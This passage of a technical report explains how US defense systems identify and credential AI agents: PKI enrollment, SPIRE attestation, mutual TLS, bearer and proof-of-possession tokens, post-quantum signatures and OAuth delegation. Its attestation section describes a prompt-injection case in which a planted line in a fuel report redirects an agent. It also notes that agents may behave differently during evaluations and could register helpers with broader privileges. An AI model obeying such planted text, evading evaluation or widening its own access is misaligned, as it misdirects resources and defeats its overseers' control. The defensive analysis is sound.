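The schedule is tight. Companies had until November 30 to respond, which left DISA ten months to choose one, test its prototype and meet the September 2027 deadline. The department has also set itself a deadline of the end of that month to reach its "target level" of zero trust. DISA also wants no unscheduled downtime for the systems that depend on the service. It could meet both deadlines with the old system and move to the new one afterward, but that would leave the defects in place for longer. The 2024 instruction gives system owners until the end of fiscal 2028 to adopt automated tools for granting access, so some could still be approving agents by hand a year after the zero trust deadline.

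DISA has restricted access to its detailed requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for a system that can handle agents. DISA is also responsible only up to the Secret level. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the office of the intelligence community's chief information officer is developing its own identity service for Top Secret work and plans to test it. It also reported that the government has no unified identity system for non-human users across agencies. Agents that combine operational data with Top Secret intelligence may therefore depend on two unfinished identity programs.

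### Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

NSA also helped write the May 2026 guidance on agents from CISA and its counterparts in the other four countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate's edition, advises that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

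Much of the office work on GenAI.mil could pass this test, but Agent Network could not, because its agents read intelligence to help commanders choose targets. The tools that summarized State Department cables and aircraft movements during the war with Iran could not pass either, if they count as agents. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot that will use AI to manage its classification process and handle sensitive military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the pilot uses agents, they would work with the data that the guidance is meant to keep from agents.

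The department can reply that the guidance is general advice for governments and companies, and that in a war the slower method may be riskier. It can also point out that commanders make the final decisions. That reduces the risk of a bad action but doesn't keep sensitive data from the agents.

The guidance isn't entirely consistent either. It advises organizations to stick to low-risk tasks, but it also recommends that several agents and a human approve "high stakes actions" and that organizations keep high-risk agents in separate domains. The agencies evidently expected some readers to go further than they advised, and they noted that agents already support mission-critical work in defense. Their conclusion is milder than their opening and recommends that organizations begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually as standards mature. On that reading, the main problem with Agent Network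 is that it started with one of the hardest uses.

The guidance recommends more identity controls than the 2024 instruction requires. Organizations should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Agents should also have to prove they are running unmodified code. This more detailed guidance is optional, but the department's system owners must follow the instruction, which contains little about agents.

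The guidance comes from cyber agencies and isn't a military regulation, so it doesn't settle what allied armed forces require of their own agents. American systems may still have to deal with those agents. The reference design includes a case in which software from a Five Eyes military needs data on the US Secret network. The ally checks the software's identity and issues its credential, and a gateway between the two networks passes the result to the American side. In 2020, some gateways couldn't verify the ally's signed statement. The 2024 instruction leaves access rules for the networks the department shares with its partners to "a future document". Until the partners agree on what checking an agent involves, an American system that admits an allied agent relies on a check that may be looser than its own.

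## How is a credential issued to an agent?

The department's 2024 access instruction requires the planning agent in the fuel example to have a certificate from the military PKI. Before signing it, the certificate authority has to be confident that the public key belongs to the agent named in the certificate. The authority can't check an agent against a photo ID, as it could a person, so it relies on the sponsor's word and on evidence from the machine where the agent runs.

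### Enrolling the planning agent

Captain Ortiz, the sponsor, first requests an identity for the agent. Her request describes the software, the server on the Secret network that will run it, and the job it will do. She proposes giving the agent access to the data it needs and limiting it to four tankers at a time.

An approver then accepts or changes those limits. The approver should be someone other than Ortiz, perhaps the brigade's operations officer, to preserve separation of duties.

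A registry gives the agent a unique identifier and stores the approval under it. In the Department of Defense's 2020 reference design, the sponsor requests the identifier from a central repository, configures the software and then adds its attributes to the record. If a later configuration change affects those attributes, someone has to update the record.

Next, the server generates a key pair for the agent and keeps the private key. The agent's software puts the agent's name and public key into a certificate request and signs the request with the private key. Without that signature, an intruder could request a certificate that linked the intruder's name to the planning agent's public key, and then pass off the agent's signed messages as his own. The Department of Defense's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025) requires the authority to check that an applicant who generates a key pair has the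 private key.

The authority compares the request with the registry entry, signs the certificate and sends it back. The agent can now prove its name, though the owner of each system still has to grant it access.

### What belongs in the registry and what belongs in the certificate

NIST's February 2026 concept paper asks which facts are essential to an agent's identity and whether they should be fixed or change with the task, but it doesn't answer either question. A reasonable approach is to put the few stable facts in the certificate and the rest in the registry.

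| Information | Registry entry | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | Yes | Yes |
| Public key | The certificate's serial number is enough | Yes |
| Issuing authority and expiry date | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsor and contact details | Yes | No |
| Purpose and limits | Yes | No |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Yes | No |
| Machines and software that may use the identity | Yes | No |
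| System or agent that created it | Yes | No |
| Whether the approval still stands | Yes | No |

Nobody can edit a certificate after the authority signs it, because any change invalidates the signature. The Department of Defense's certificate policy requires the authority to revoke a certificate if an authorization it contains is withdrawn, and any replacement needs a new key. If the planning agent's certificate included the four-tanker limit, cutting the limit to two would require a new certificate and key pair. Every service the agent contacts also receives its certificate, and the transport battalion doesn't need to know which databases the agent reads. The drawback of keeping these details in the registry instead is that a service that needs them must be able to reach it.

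The private key belongs in neither place. If the registry stored private keys, anyone who broke into it could impersonate every agent.

The military policy requires each credential holder's name to be unique across the department, even among past holders, and a non-person entity (NPE) must not have a name that looks like a person's. Typical NPE names are a domain name, a serial number or the name of an application process. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners warn of attackers who publish agents under names similar to legitimate ones. A uniqueness rule would allow both "fuel-planner-1" and "fuel-planner-l", which ends in a letter, because software treats them as different names, and the person approving the request might not notice the difference.

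The same agencies recommend that developers build each agent as "a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates, and that the registry tie each identity to an authorized role. They say that attackers can steal keys when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them badly. If each agent has its own key, an attacker can still steal one but gets only that agent's access.

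They advise periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, which can reveal two kinds of error. A running agent that isn't in the registry may be an intruder's, or its owner may have skipped the paperwork. An entry with no running agent may have a forgotten credential. However, a daily comparison would miss most helpers that run for 40 seconds, so the network would have to register those as they start.

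The guidance says agents should not be able to modify their own privileges. If the planning agent could add any entry to the registry, and not only entries for pre-approved types of helper, it could get around this rule by registering a helper with broader access than its own.

### How can software prove what it is before it has a secret?

The enrollment above leaves out how the authority verifies that the certificate request came from the planning agent and not from some other program on the network. The signature proves only that the sender has the private key, and any program can generate a key pair.

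Ortiz could give the agent a one-time password to send with its request. But then she has to store that password somewhere the agent can read it, and whoever reads it first can claim the agent's identity. If the server restarts while she is asleep, the agent may need another password. Encrypting the password doesn't help much, because the agent then needs a key to decrypt it. Engineers call this need for an initial secret the "secret zero" problem.

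The issuer usually identifies software by querying the system that started it. A program can supply a false name, but the operating system records which file it came from and which account it runs under. The program can't change those records unless it has taken over the operating system. This kind of evidence, about what software is running and on which machine, is called attestation.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

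SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running software and giving it credentials. SPIRE is free software that implements it. NIST lists them as one way to identify and authenticate agents. Otsuka and colleagues rate this approach the most mature of the authentication standards they reviewed, though it covers only identity, not what an agent is allowed to do.

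A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, such as the brigade's logistics network, and a path within it, such as "planning-agent". The credential is a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which can be a certificate or a signed token. SPIRE has a central server, which signs SVIDs, and a small program on each machine. That program is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it contains no AI, so "node program" is clearer.

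With certificates, the process works like this:

1. An administrator registers the planning agent on the SPIRE server. The entry contains its name, the machine where it may run and the properties that its process must have, such as a particular user account and a particular container image. (A container image is a package with a program and the files it needs.)
2. The node program on that machine contacts the SPIRE server and proves which machine it is on. It may present a signed statement from the cloud provider, a signature from a security chip or a one-time token. If the evidence is good, the server gives the node program its own certificate.
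3. The SPIRE server sends the node program the entries for that machine only. The node program generates a key pair for each entry and gets the server to sign a certificate for it.
4. The planning agent starts and asks the node program for its identity over a connection inside the machine. It doesn't present a password. The node program asks the operating system which process is calling, and looks up the process's account and container image.
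5. The node program compares these properties with the registered entries. If they match, it gives the planning agent the certificate and private key. If they don't, the planning agent gets nothing.
6. The certificate lasts an hour by default. About halfway through, the node program obtains a new key pair and certificate and passes them on. If an administrator deletes the entry, the renewals stop.

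If an administrator uses a one-time token in step 2, the first-credential problem remains because someone still has to deliver a secret, but only once per machine instead of once per agent. The design also limits the damage from a break-in, since an intruder who takes over one machine can impersonate the agents registered there but can't get certificates for agents on other machines.

Whether this check can tell one agent from another depends heavily on which properties the administrator chooses. Many agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python. If the entry requires only the hash of the program file, that hash is Python's, and any other Python script on that machine can get the planning agent's certificate. The hash of the whole container image is a better test because the image includes the agent's own code.

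Administrators also have to decide whether copies of an agent should share a name. According to Otsuka and colleagues, workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies without anyone enrolling each one. SPIRE doesn't do this automatically. Copies that match the same entry get the same name, and those on the same machine normally also get the same key. To follow the Five Eyes advice for every copy, an administrator would need entries that also depend on something unique to each copy, such as the label the container platform gives it.

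### What a hardware root of trust adds

SPIRE's check of the process depends on accurate information from the operating system. An intruder who controls the operating system can make it identify malicious software as the planning agent. A hardware root of trust is a component that holds keys and records evidence independently of the operating system. In most servers it is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or an equivalent part of the processor.

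When the server starts, its built-in software computes a hash of the next piece of software and sends it to the TPM before running that software. Each piece then does the same for the one after it. The TPM combines each new measurement with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ∥ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ∥ means joining two strings of data. Software can add a measurement but can't set the value directly. Malware that loads partway through the process therefore can't erase the record of its own loading, because the previous piece of code recorded the malware's hash before the malware ran. Finding further measurements that would restore the normal value would take an impractical amount of computing.

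To check the machine, a verifier sends the TPM a random number. The TPM signs that number and the value it has recorded, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier then compares the value with the one it expects from an approved machine. Someone who copies the server's disk can't produce the signature, and if an attacker altered the operating system before startup, the value won't match.

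The record covers only what loaded at startup, so its value stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug in the approved operating system an hour later. Ordinary updates do change the value, so administrators have to keep the list of approved values current or they will lock out their own machines. In SPIRE, the TPM may protect the machine's key while the planning agent's key sits in ordinary memory.

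NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware and how an organization would enforce that. Otsuka and colleagues argue that without this tie, nobody can ensure that only one copy of an agent is using an identity. Tying the planning agent to one server would be reasonable, but an agent that moves between machines in a cloud would need to be tied to a group of approved machines.

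American military policy sets a lower minimum strength for software credentials than for a person's smart card. The Department of Defense's certificate policy requires the credential of a non-person entity (NPE) to meet at least the middle of three levels. According to the reference design, that level includes private keys held in software that allows them to be copied.

### What attestation can't show

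Attestation is useful because it shows whether the running software is the software that somebody tested. If the approver accepted version 3 of the planning agent after a week of trials, a matching hash shows that the container is still version 3. But workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, and an agent's behavior also depends on much that is outside the container.

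The model often runs on a different server from the agent's code. The planning agent's container, for example, may hold a few hundred lines of code that send questions to the model. If the people who run the model's server replace the model, the container's hash doesn't change. That server could provide its own attestation, with a hash of the model's weights, but the authority would have to ask for it. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, doesn't help because nothing links it cryptographically to the model in use.

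Attestation also doesn't cover the text an agent reads. Suppose someone adds a line to Site B's consumption report telling the agent to send the site's fuel elsewhere. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Obeying the line doesn't change the agent's code, so every hash still matches and SPIRE renews its certificate on schedule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they are running "expected and unmodified code", and this agent could still do so. They also warn that agents and tools may load new packages while they run, which a check at startup would miss.

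An agent's goals are harder still to verify. A hash can show that two copies of a model are identical, but not what either will try to do. Testing gives some evidence, but the Five Eyes agencies note that agents may change their behavior during evaluations. An authority could therefore correctly certify an agent as the approved version even if the approver misjudged how that version behaves.

### How the US military issues certificates to software

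The Department of Defense's certificate policy has two types of certificate for NPEs. Neither is specifically for AI agents.

A "Medium NPE" certificate requires a human sponsor, who is responsible for protecting the private key and using it correctly. This is stricter than the reference design, which lets an organization be the sponsor. It also partly fills the gap in the 2024 instruction, which doesn't require a named human. The sponsor gives the authority the NPE's name and public key, contact details, and any permissions to include in the certificate. The authority must authenticate the sponsor, either electronically or in person, and check that the sponsor is allowed to make the request. A replacement sponsor must review whether each NPE should still receive certificates.

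This procedure checks Ortiz much more carefully than it checks the agent. The authority must confirm her identity and validate the information she supplies, but for this route the policy doesn't require attestation of the software that holds the key. That was reasonable for a web server that an administrator set up by hand, but it works less well for an agent that starts its own helpers.

An "Internal NPE" (non-person entity) certificate works only within the department and relies on the network rather than a human sponsor. An authorized person approves connecting the NPE, the network authenticates it when it requests a certificate, and a network component confirms its attributes to the certificate authority. This is fairly close to SPIRE's approach and suits agents better. The policy isn't entirely clear about who is accountable, because one section places all NPEs under a human sponsor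 while another exempts Internal NPEs from that requirement. A unit could satisfy both sections by naming a sponsor for the system that creates the agents.

Internal certificates come from separate root authorities, one for each level of classification. An agent can't use an internal certificate to communicate with systems outside the department, so an agent that works with an ally's software would need the other type. On Secret networks, the arrangement depends on approval from the body that governs the PKI for national security systems, and that body can withdraw its approval.

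The Department of Defense's public guidance for system owners describes a manual process in which an application generates a certificate request and a registration authority, the office that verifies applicants, must approve it. The department's test environment also sends requests for server certificates to a local registration authority. The department's NPE system is faster. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, it lets authorized administrators and registered sponsors obtain certificates one at a time or in bulk without that approval.

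The policy sets a maximum lifetime for each type of certificate. The holder can use a valid certificate to request the next one, provided that the name stays the same and the new certificate expires by the next required in-person identity check. For Medium NPE certificates, those checks can be up to nine years apart, so the holder could keep renewing for that long without the sponsor appearing in person.

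The Department of Defense has tried to automate renewal with Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST), a protocol that lets a device request a certificate for a new key on its own. In tests in late 2019, the department's operational test office, DOT&E, found that this worked inconsistently, particularly on network switches, and that vendors hadn't fully implemented the necessary protocols. Automated renewal had not improved four years later. DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2*, from its fiscal 2023 report, rated it "not operationally effective" and found that few had adopted it. The program office had no technical way to fix it on the devices, and the testers did not plan to test it again.

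The department finished delivering its non-person entity (NPE) system on the unclassified and Secret networks in September 2024. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2* rates the system as effective overall and doesn't mention Enrollment over Secure Transport (EST). The reported failures involved devices, so software agents might do better with a different method. But the public test record gives little reason to assume the department can already renew agents' certificates automatically on a large scale.

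The security of the issuing system matters even more than the security of an agent's key. Someone who steals a key can impersonate one agent, but someone who controls the issuing system can create validly signed certificates for agents that never existed. A service that also checks the registry might catch them, unless the attacker could change the registry as well. DOT&E had judged the NPE system unable to withstand moderately capable attackers. The program office had fixed all but one of the problems by the end of fiscal 2024, but the decision on full deployment came before it had fixed the last one or run further operational cyber tests on the system.

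### Agents that run for minutes

The Department of Defense's 2020 reference design includes a pattern for issuing certificates to short-lived software. The parent system generates the key pairs and submits the certificate requests to the certificate authority, which returns the certificates almost immediately. The parent then distributes the certificates and private keys. When the software finishes, the parent asks the authority to revoke the certificates. The authority can also issue them with a short lifetime.

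A human can't approve each request at this scale. The design's cloud example needs 50,000 certificates, which would take one official about 833 hours at one minute each, but the software runs for only 72 hours. Requesting the certificates in bulk removes that delay, but the parent then holds every private key, at least briefly. An attacker who took over the parent then could impersonate every copy. In SPIRE, each machine's node program generates only the keys for that machine, so an attacker who took over one node program would not get the keys for every copy.

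SPIRE is also fast enough for a helper that runs for 40 seconds. If an administrator has already registered that type of helper, the node program will usually have a certificate ready before the helper requests it. But the default lifetime of one hour is too long, because the certificate would remain valid for more than 59 minutes after the helper finished. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, but the completion time is not always predictable, and a certificate that expires too early stops the work.

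With short lifetimes and automatic renewal, no one has to guess how long an agent will need its credential. The computing load is manageable. If 1,000 agents ran all day on five-minute certificates and renewed them halfway through, the certificate authority would issue 576,000 certificates a day, or about seven a second. But the authority would have to be available almost constantly, because an outage of two and a half minutes could stop some agents from authenticating. With one-hour certificates, also renewed halfway through, agents could keep authenticating through an outage of up to half an hour.

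A local issuer would reduce that dependence. A SPIRE server inside the brigade's part of the network could issue certificates to the helpers, and the Department of Defense's Internal NPE authority could certify the server. However, under the department's certificate policy, a certification authority can't begin work until the department has approved a detailed statement of its practices. The reference design listed two Microsoft cloud tools for locally trusted certificates in 2020, when both tools still lacked the necessary approvals. A unit without an approved local issuer may be tempted to give all its helpers one long-lived certificate, so that they would share a key.

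## How does a service verify an agent's credential?

On Tuesday evening, the planning agent in the fuel example connects to the stock database to find out how much diesel Site B has left. The agent has a certificate from the military PKI and the matching private key. Before answering, the database has to check that the certificate is valid and that the caller is the agent named in it. The agent also has to check the database's identity, because a false stock figure from an impostor could leave Site B without fuel.

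### The mutual TLS handshake

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a person visits a website, usually only the site presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides do. The current version, TLS 1.3, works like this:

1. The agent sends a new random number, a temporary public key and a list of the algorithms it supports.
2. The database replies with its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other's temporary public key, and both arrive at the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't work out. They use it to encrypt the rest of the conversation.
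3. The database sends its certificate and asks for the agent's. It also uses its private key to sign a hash of all the messages so far.
4. The agent checks the certificate and the signature, and confirms that the certificate names the database it meant to reach.
5. The agent sends its own certificate and signs a hash of the messages with its own private key.
6. The database checks the agent's certificate and signature. If anything is wrong, it closes the connection.

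In step 6, the database follows a chain of signatures. The authority that issued the agent's certificate has its own certificate, signed by a root authority. An administrator installed the root's public key in the database in advance. The database uses that key to verify the issuing authority's certificate, then uses the key in that certificate to verify the agent's. It must also confirm that the issuer's certificate belongs to an authority. Otherwise the planning agent could sign a certificate in the transport agent's name, and the chain would still lead back to the root.

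By default, any root on the stock database's list can certify any name, so a short list is safer. The database needs only the department's roots, while an ordinary laptop trusts more than a hundred commercial ones.

The database then compares its clock with the certificate's start and expiry times. A clock that is a few minutes off hardly matters if certificates last a year, but shorter lifetimes leave less room for error. If certificates last an hour and the agent renews them halfway through, a clock that runs 35 minutes fast would block new connections for the last five minutes before each renewal. The database also checks whether the certificate has been revoked, either by consulting a published list or by asking the authority.

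A thief could pass all these checks with a copy of the certificate, which isn't secret because the planning agent sends it to every service it connects to. The agent's signature in step 5 proves that the caller holds the private key. The signed messages include both random numbers and both temporary keys, so the signature is useless on any other connection. A rogue service that the agent contacts therefore can't forward the signature to the stock database and pose as the agent.

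TLS doesn't repeat these checks while a connection stays open. If the agent connects on Tuesday evening with a one-hour certificate, it can still be connected the next morning, even though the certificate has expired. The database has to close old connections itself, or short certificate lifetimes achieve little.

Another weak point is the proxy, a machine that many organizations put in front of a service to spread the load or inspect traffic. The proxy completes the handshake and passes the agent's name to the database as ordinary text. An intruder who reaches the database by another route can therefore send any agent's name, unless the database accepts such messages only from the proxy.

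### Checking an access token

The database may also require an access token. The agent gets one from an authorization server, which authenticates the agent and then issues a token for a particular purpose. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are short lists of facts with a signature attached.

The database verifies the token's signature with the issuer's public key, so nobody can change "read" to "write" without invalidating the token. The database should take both the key and the expected algorithm from its own settings. Some early software read the algorithm from the token and accepted "none" as a value, so anyone could forge a token.

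A service should accept a signed token only if it trusts the issuer. The stock database should reject tokens from a test network's authorization server, even if their signatures are valid, because that server isn't on its list of trusted issuers.

The token also names the service it is for. If the planning agent sends a token to a weather service that an attacker controls, the attacker could try the same token on the stock database. The database would refuse it because the token names the weather service. Finally, the database checks the expiry time, as it does for a certificate.

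### Why stolen tokens work, and how to stop them

A stolen token can pass all four checks, because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. Static API keys work the same way but are worse, because in many systems they have no built-in expiry date, and they often give access to everything a service offers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, points out that neither kind of credential proves identity. People often leave both kinds unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents increase the risk by carrying them across many tools and networks, any of which could leak them.

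Proof-of-possession schemes tie a token to a private key, so a copy of the token is useless by itself. To make a certificate-bound token, the authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate into it. When the agent connects by mutual TLS, the database compares that hash with a hash of the certificate from the handshake. A thief who copies the token can't complete the handshake as the planning agent without that agent's private key.

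This adds almost no work to each request, but the database must receive the agent's certificate, which a proxy may not pass on. It also works poorly with short-lived certificates. If SPIRE replaces the agent's certificate every half hour, the old token won't match the new certificate, so the agent needs a new token each time too.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) works without mutual TLS. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short proof that contains the request's address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The database checks that the proof is recent, that it matches the request, and that the key used to sign it matches the key hash in the token. It can also reject a proof that reuses a number it has seen before.

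The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it would still be valid if someone used a compromised proxy to change "four tankers" to "forty tankers". Neither scheme helps if an intruder controls the agent's machine, because the intruder can use the private key without removing it. NIST therefore recommends DPoP as a remedy for "many" kinds of token theft, not all.

### What a valid credential proves

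A successful handshake shows that whoever is at the other end can use the planning agent's private key, and that an authority the database trusts linked that key to the agent's name. A valid token also shows that the issuer granted some kind of access for some period. The database still has to decide whether to allow the particular query.

How much the database can trust the name in a certificate depends on the issuer, even though the handshake looks the same. A one-hour certificate from SPIRE is recent evidence that a process with the right properties was running on the right machine. A certificate that someone has kept renewing under the military's "Medium NPE" rules may show only that Captain Ortiz vouched for the agent years ago.

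The service also can't tell from the handshake why the agent is making a request. An agent obeying a planted instruction presents the same genuine certificate and token as it would otherwise. Likewise, the agent can confirm that it has reached the real stock database, but not that the clerk entered the right figure for Site B's diesel.

### Accepting another organization's agents

So far, the agent and the database have trusted the same authorities. Suppose the Army's transport agent needs to look up aircraft on an Air Force system that has a separate identity service. The Air Force could also enroll the agent, but then the Army and the Air Force would both have to keep track of it. Alternatively, they could use federation, in which one organization accepts identities that another has issued.

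The two services could exchange root keys. Under SPIFFE, the standard that SPIRE implements, each organization can publish its current root keys for the other to fetch regularly. The Air Force system should accept the Army's root keys only for certificates with Army names. Otherwise, an attacker who took over an Army certificate authority could issue certificates in the names of Air Force software.

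Alternatively, the Army's identity service could authenticate the agent and sign a statement about it, called an assertion, which the Air Force system would accept in place of its own check. Organizations often route assertions through a hub. Ten organizations would need 45 arrangements to deal with each other directly, but only ten with a hub. A typical hub verifies the Army's assertion and issues a new one that the Air Force trusts. However, someone who took over the hub could impersonate any organization's users to all the others.

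The organizations also have to agree on what the assertions mean. If the Army describes an agent as approved for Secret data, the Air Force needs to know what testing the approval involved and who is responsible for the agent. It also needs to be told promptly if the Army withdraws the approval.

DISA runs a hub that lets parts of the department accept each other's identity assertions while keeping their own identity services. In September 2025 the hub worked only on the unclassified network, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* (2025). The Army was ready to connect on SIPRNet, the Secret network, but had no pilot to join, and partners on classified networks relied on "existing, more limited methods". The planning agent works on SIPRNet, so it couldn't have used the hub.

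The hub also has the "severe latency" that DISA complained of, as Mitchell reported, but an agent could avoid most of the delay by reusing its tokens. If each trip through the hub took two seconds and each token lasted an hour, an agent that ran continuously would wait 48 seconds a day. However, a thief would have up to an hour to use a stolen bearer token.

Public descriptions of the hub mention only people. DISA's solicitation refers to "DoW users" and to knowing "who is on the network". The technology does not exclude agents, since an assertion can name a program as easily as a person, but there is no public evidence that the hub accepts them today.

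Defense-Aerospace also reported that Army commanders would decide, within the department's policy, how far to federate with outside units. One brigade might therefore accept an allied agent that another refuses.

### If someone can forge the signatures

All of these checks are reliable only if nobody can work out a private key from the public one. An attacker who worked out an issuing authority's private key could create a certificate for any agent, and the stock database would accept it. The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) warns that an adversary who broke its PKI could impersonate legitimate users and gain "unfettered access" to its systems.

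The strategy's main concern is quantum computers. Today's certificates mostly rely on RSA or on elliptic-curve signatures, such as ECDSA with the P-384 curve. A large enough quantum computer could break both using Shor's algorithm. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had built such a machine by June 2026. It also explains that longer keys wouldn't solve the problem, since a safe RSA key would take up many gigabytes. The alternative is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematical problems.

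On December 2, 2026, NSA (2026) urged the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

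They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures. If they do, agents' credentials are at more risk than the usual advice assumes. Engineers have tended to upgrade encryption first because an adversary can record encrypted traffic and read it once a quantum computer exists. A forged signature is useful only while services still trust the key, so upgrading signatures seemed less urgent. That reasoning is weaker if an attack might not need a quantum computer. Short-lived certificates offer only partial protection because, even if an attacker has just an hour to break an agent's key, they might have years to break the root key.

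NSA's required set of algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) expected no major changes to the suite. But around the start of December, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The company said that the method does not break ML-DSA in practice, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked that research to NSA's call. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses the government meant are unrelated to Anthropic's research.

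The case for switching is still strong, because a quantum computer would break P-384 and no practical attack on ML-DSA is known. The research is also a good reason to build systems that can change algorithms again.

### What larger signatures mean for agents

The new signatures are about 48 times as large as the old ones. The last row of the table includes only the long-term keys and signatures in a mutual TLS handshake, assuming that each side sends its own certificate and its issuing authority's.

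| | ECDSA P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 97 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| One mutual TLS handshake | 964 bytes | 38,130 bytes |

Inside a data center, the extra data makes little difference. An agent that opened a new connection every 12 seconds would exchange about 275 megabytes of keys and signatures a day, up from 7. On a radio or satellite link that carries 64 kilobits a second, each handshake would take nearly five seconds, up from about an eighth of a second. Keeping connections open would avoid most of the delay, but the database would then check the agent's certificate less often.

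Tokens could cause more trouble because agents send them with every request. An ML-DSA-87 signature written as text is about 6,200 characters long. A DPoP proof also includes a public key, which brings the total to more than 9,600 characters. By default, many web servers reject any header line over about 8,000 characters. Certificate-bound tokens don't need a separate proof, so they may suit post-quantum systems better.

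Anyone who doubts ML-DSA could pair it with an older kind of signature. *PQ/T Dual Certs in TLS* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would let each side present both an old certificate chain and a new one, so an attacker would have to break both. Adding the old chain, which uses P-384, would make the handshake only about 2.5 percent larger. However, the IETF's *CNSA2 TLS Profile* (2025), a draft of the rules for national security systems, lists only ML-DSA-87 for signatures.

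### Retiring the old signatures

Otto reported that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. The Department of War strategy requires all department systems to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and use it by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. The department, including DISA, must upgrade the PKI at every classification level as commercial products become available.

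According to Ivezic (2026) in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, found that vendors were already shipping post-quantum key exchange but that post-quantum signatures lagged. Key exchange protects the secret in step 2 of the handshake. A future quantum computer might therefore be unable to decrypt an agent's conversation but still able to forge the other party's identity. Under the department's strategy, a system with post-quantum key exchange but not post-quantum signatures doesn't count as fully post-quantum.

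The detailed rules aren't final either. NSA's advisory tells organizations to move to TLS 1.3 with approved settings, but the public specification, *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for TLS 1.3* (Becker and Jenkins, 2026), was still a draft under review in September. *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for Certificates* (Jenkins, 2026), which set out the matching rules for certificates and revocation lists in July, was also a draft.

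Agents' certificates may be the easiest part to change. Once the software on both sides supports it, SPIRE could issue an agent a new kind of certificate at its next renewal, while a person needs a new smart card if the old one can't handle the new algorithm. Hardware will take longer. NSA warns that the security chips used to verify machines may be impossible to update, and the department expects to replace many of them.

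Issuing new certificates doesn't protect the stock database while it still accepts old ones, because an attacker would forge an old one. The database can't refuse the old P-384 certificates until every agent, person and partner that needs access has switched. Allies add to the wait because their algorithms may differ. Banerjee and colleagues note that Germany's recommendations largely match the American ones but differ on specific algorithms. A German agent could therefore have a valid post-quantum certificate that an American database can't verify.

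## How is authority passed to an agent, and how are its actions traced?

The vehicle-booking service in the fuel example can use a certificate to confirm that the transport agent is calling, but not to establish on whose authority the agent is requesting four tankers. An investigator will also need to know this if the diesel later goes missing. The answer depends on how Captain Ortiz's authority reached the transport agent and what each system recorded along the way.

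### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a widely used set of standards for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. In impersonation, the agent's token identifies only Ortiz, so the booking service cannot distinguish the agent from her. In delegation, the token identifies both of them and shows that the agent is acting for her.

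Impersonation is safer than borrowing a login, because the token can expire within minutes and work at only one service. But the log still shows only Ortiz. Impersonation is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 access instruction's ban on software sharing a person's identifier. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. It recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent.

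### Token exchange, step by step

When Ortiz approves the fuel job, she logs in with her smart card, and the authorization server issues a token that records her approval. The token can include a field called "may_act", which names the planning agent as a program allowed to act for her. The agent can't use this token at the stock database. It has to exchange it first:

1. The planning agent connects to the authorization server and authenticates with its own certificate.
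2. It sends Ortiz's token as the "subject token", which shows whom it is acting for, and a token of its own as the "actor token". It also specifies the service it wants to use and the access it needs there.
3. The server validates both tokens, checks that Ortiz allowed this agent to act for her, and compares the request with its policy.
4. If everything is in order, the server issues a new, short-lived token for that one service.
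5. The agent presents the new token to the stock database.

Simplified, the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "issuer":   "authorization server",
  "subject":  "Capt. Ortiz",
  "actor":    "planning-agent",
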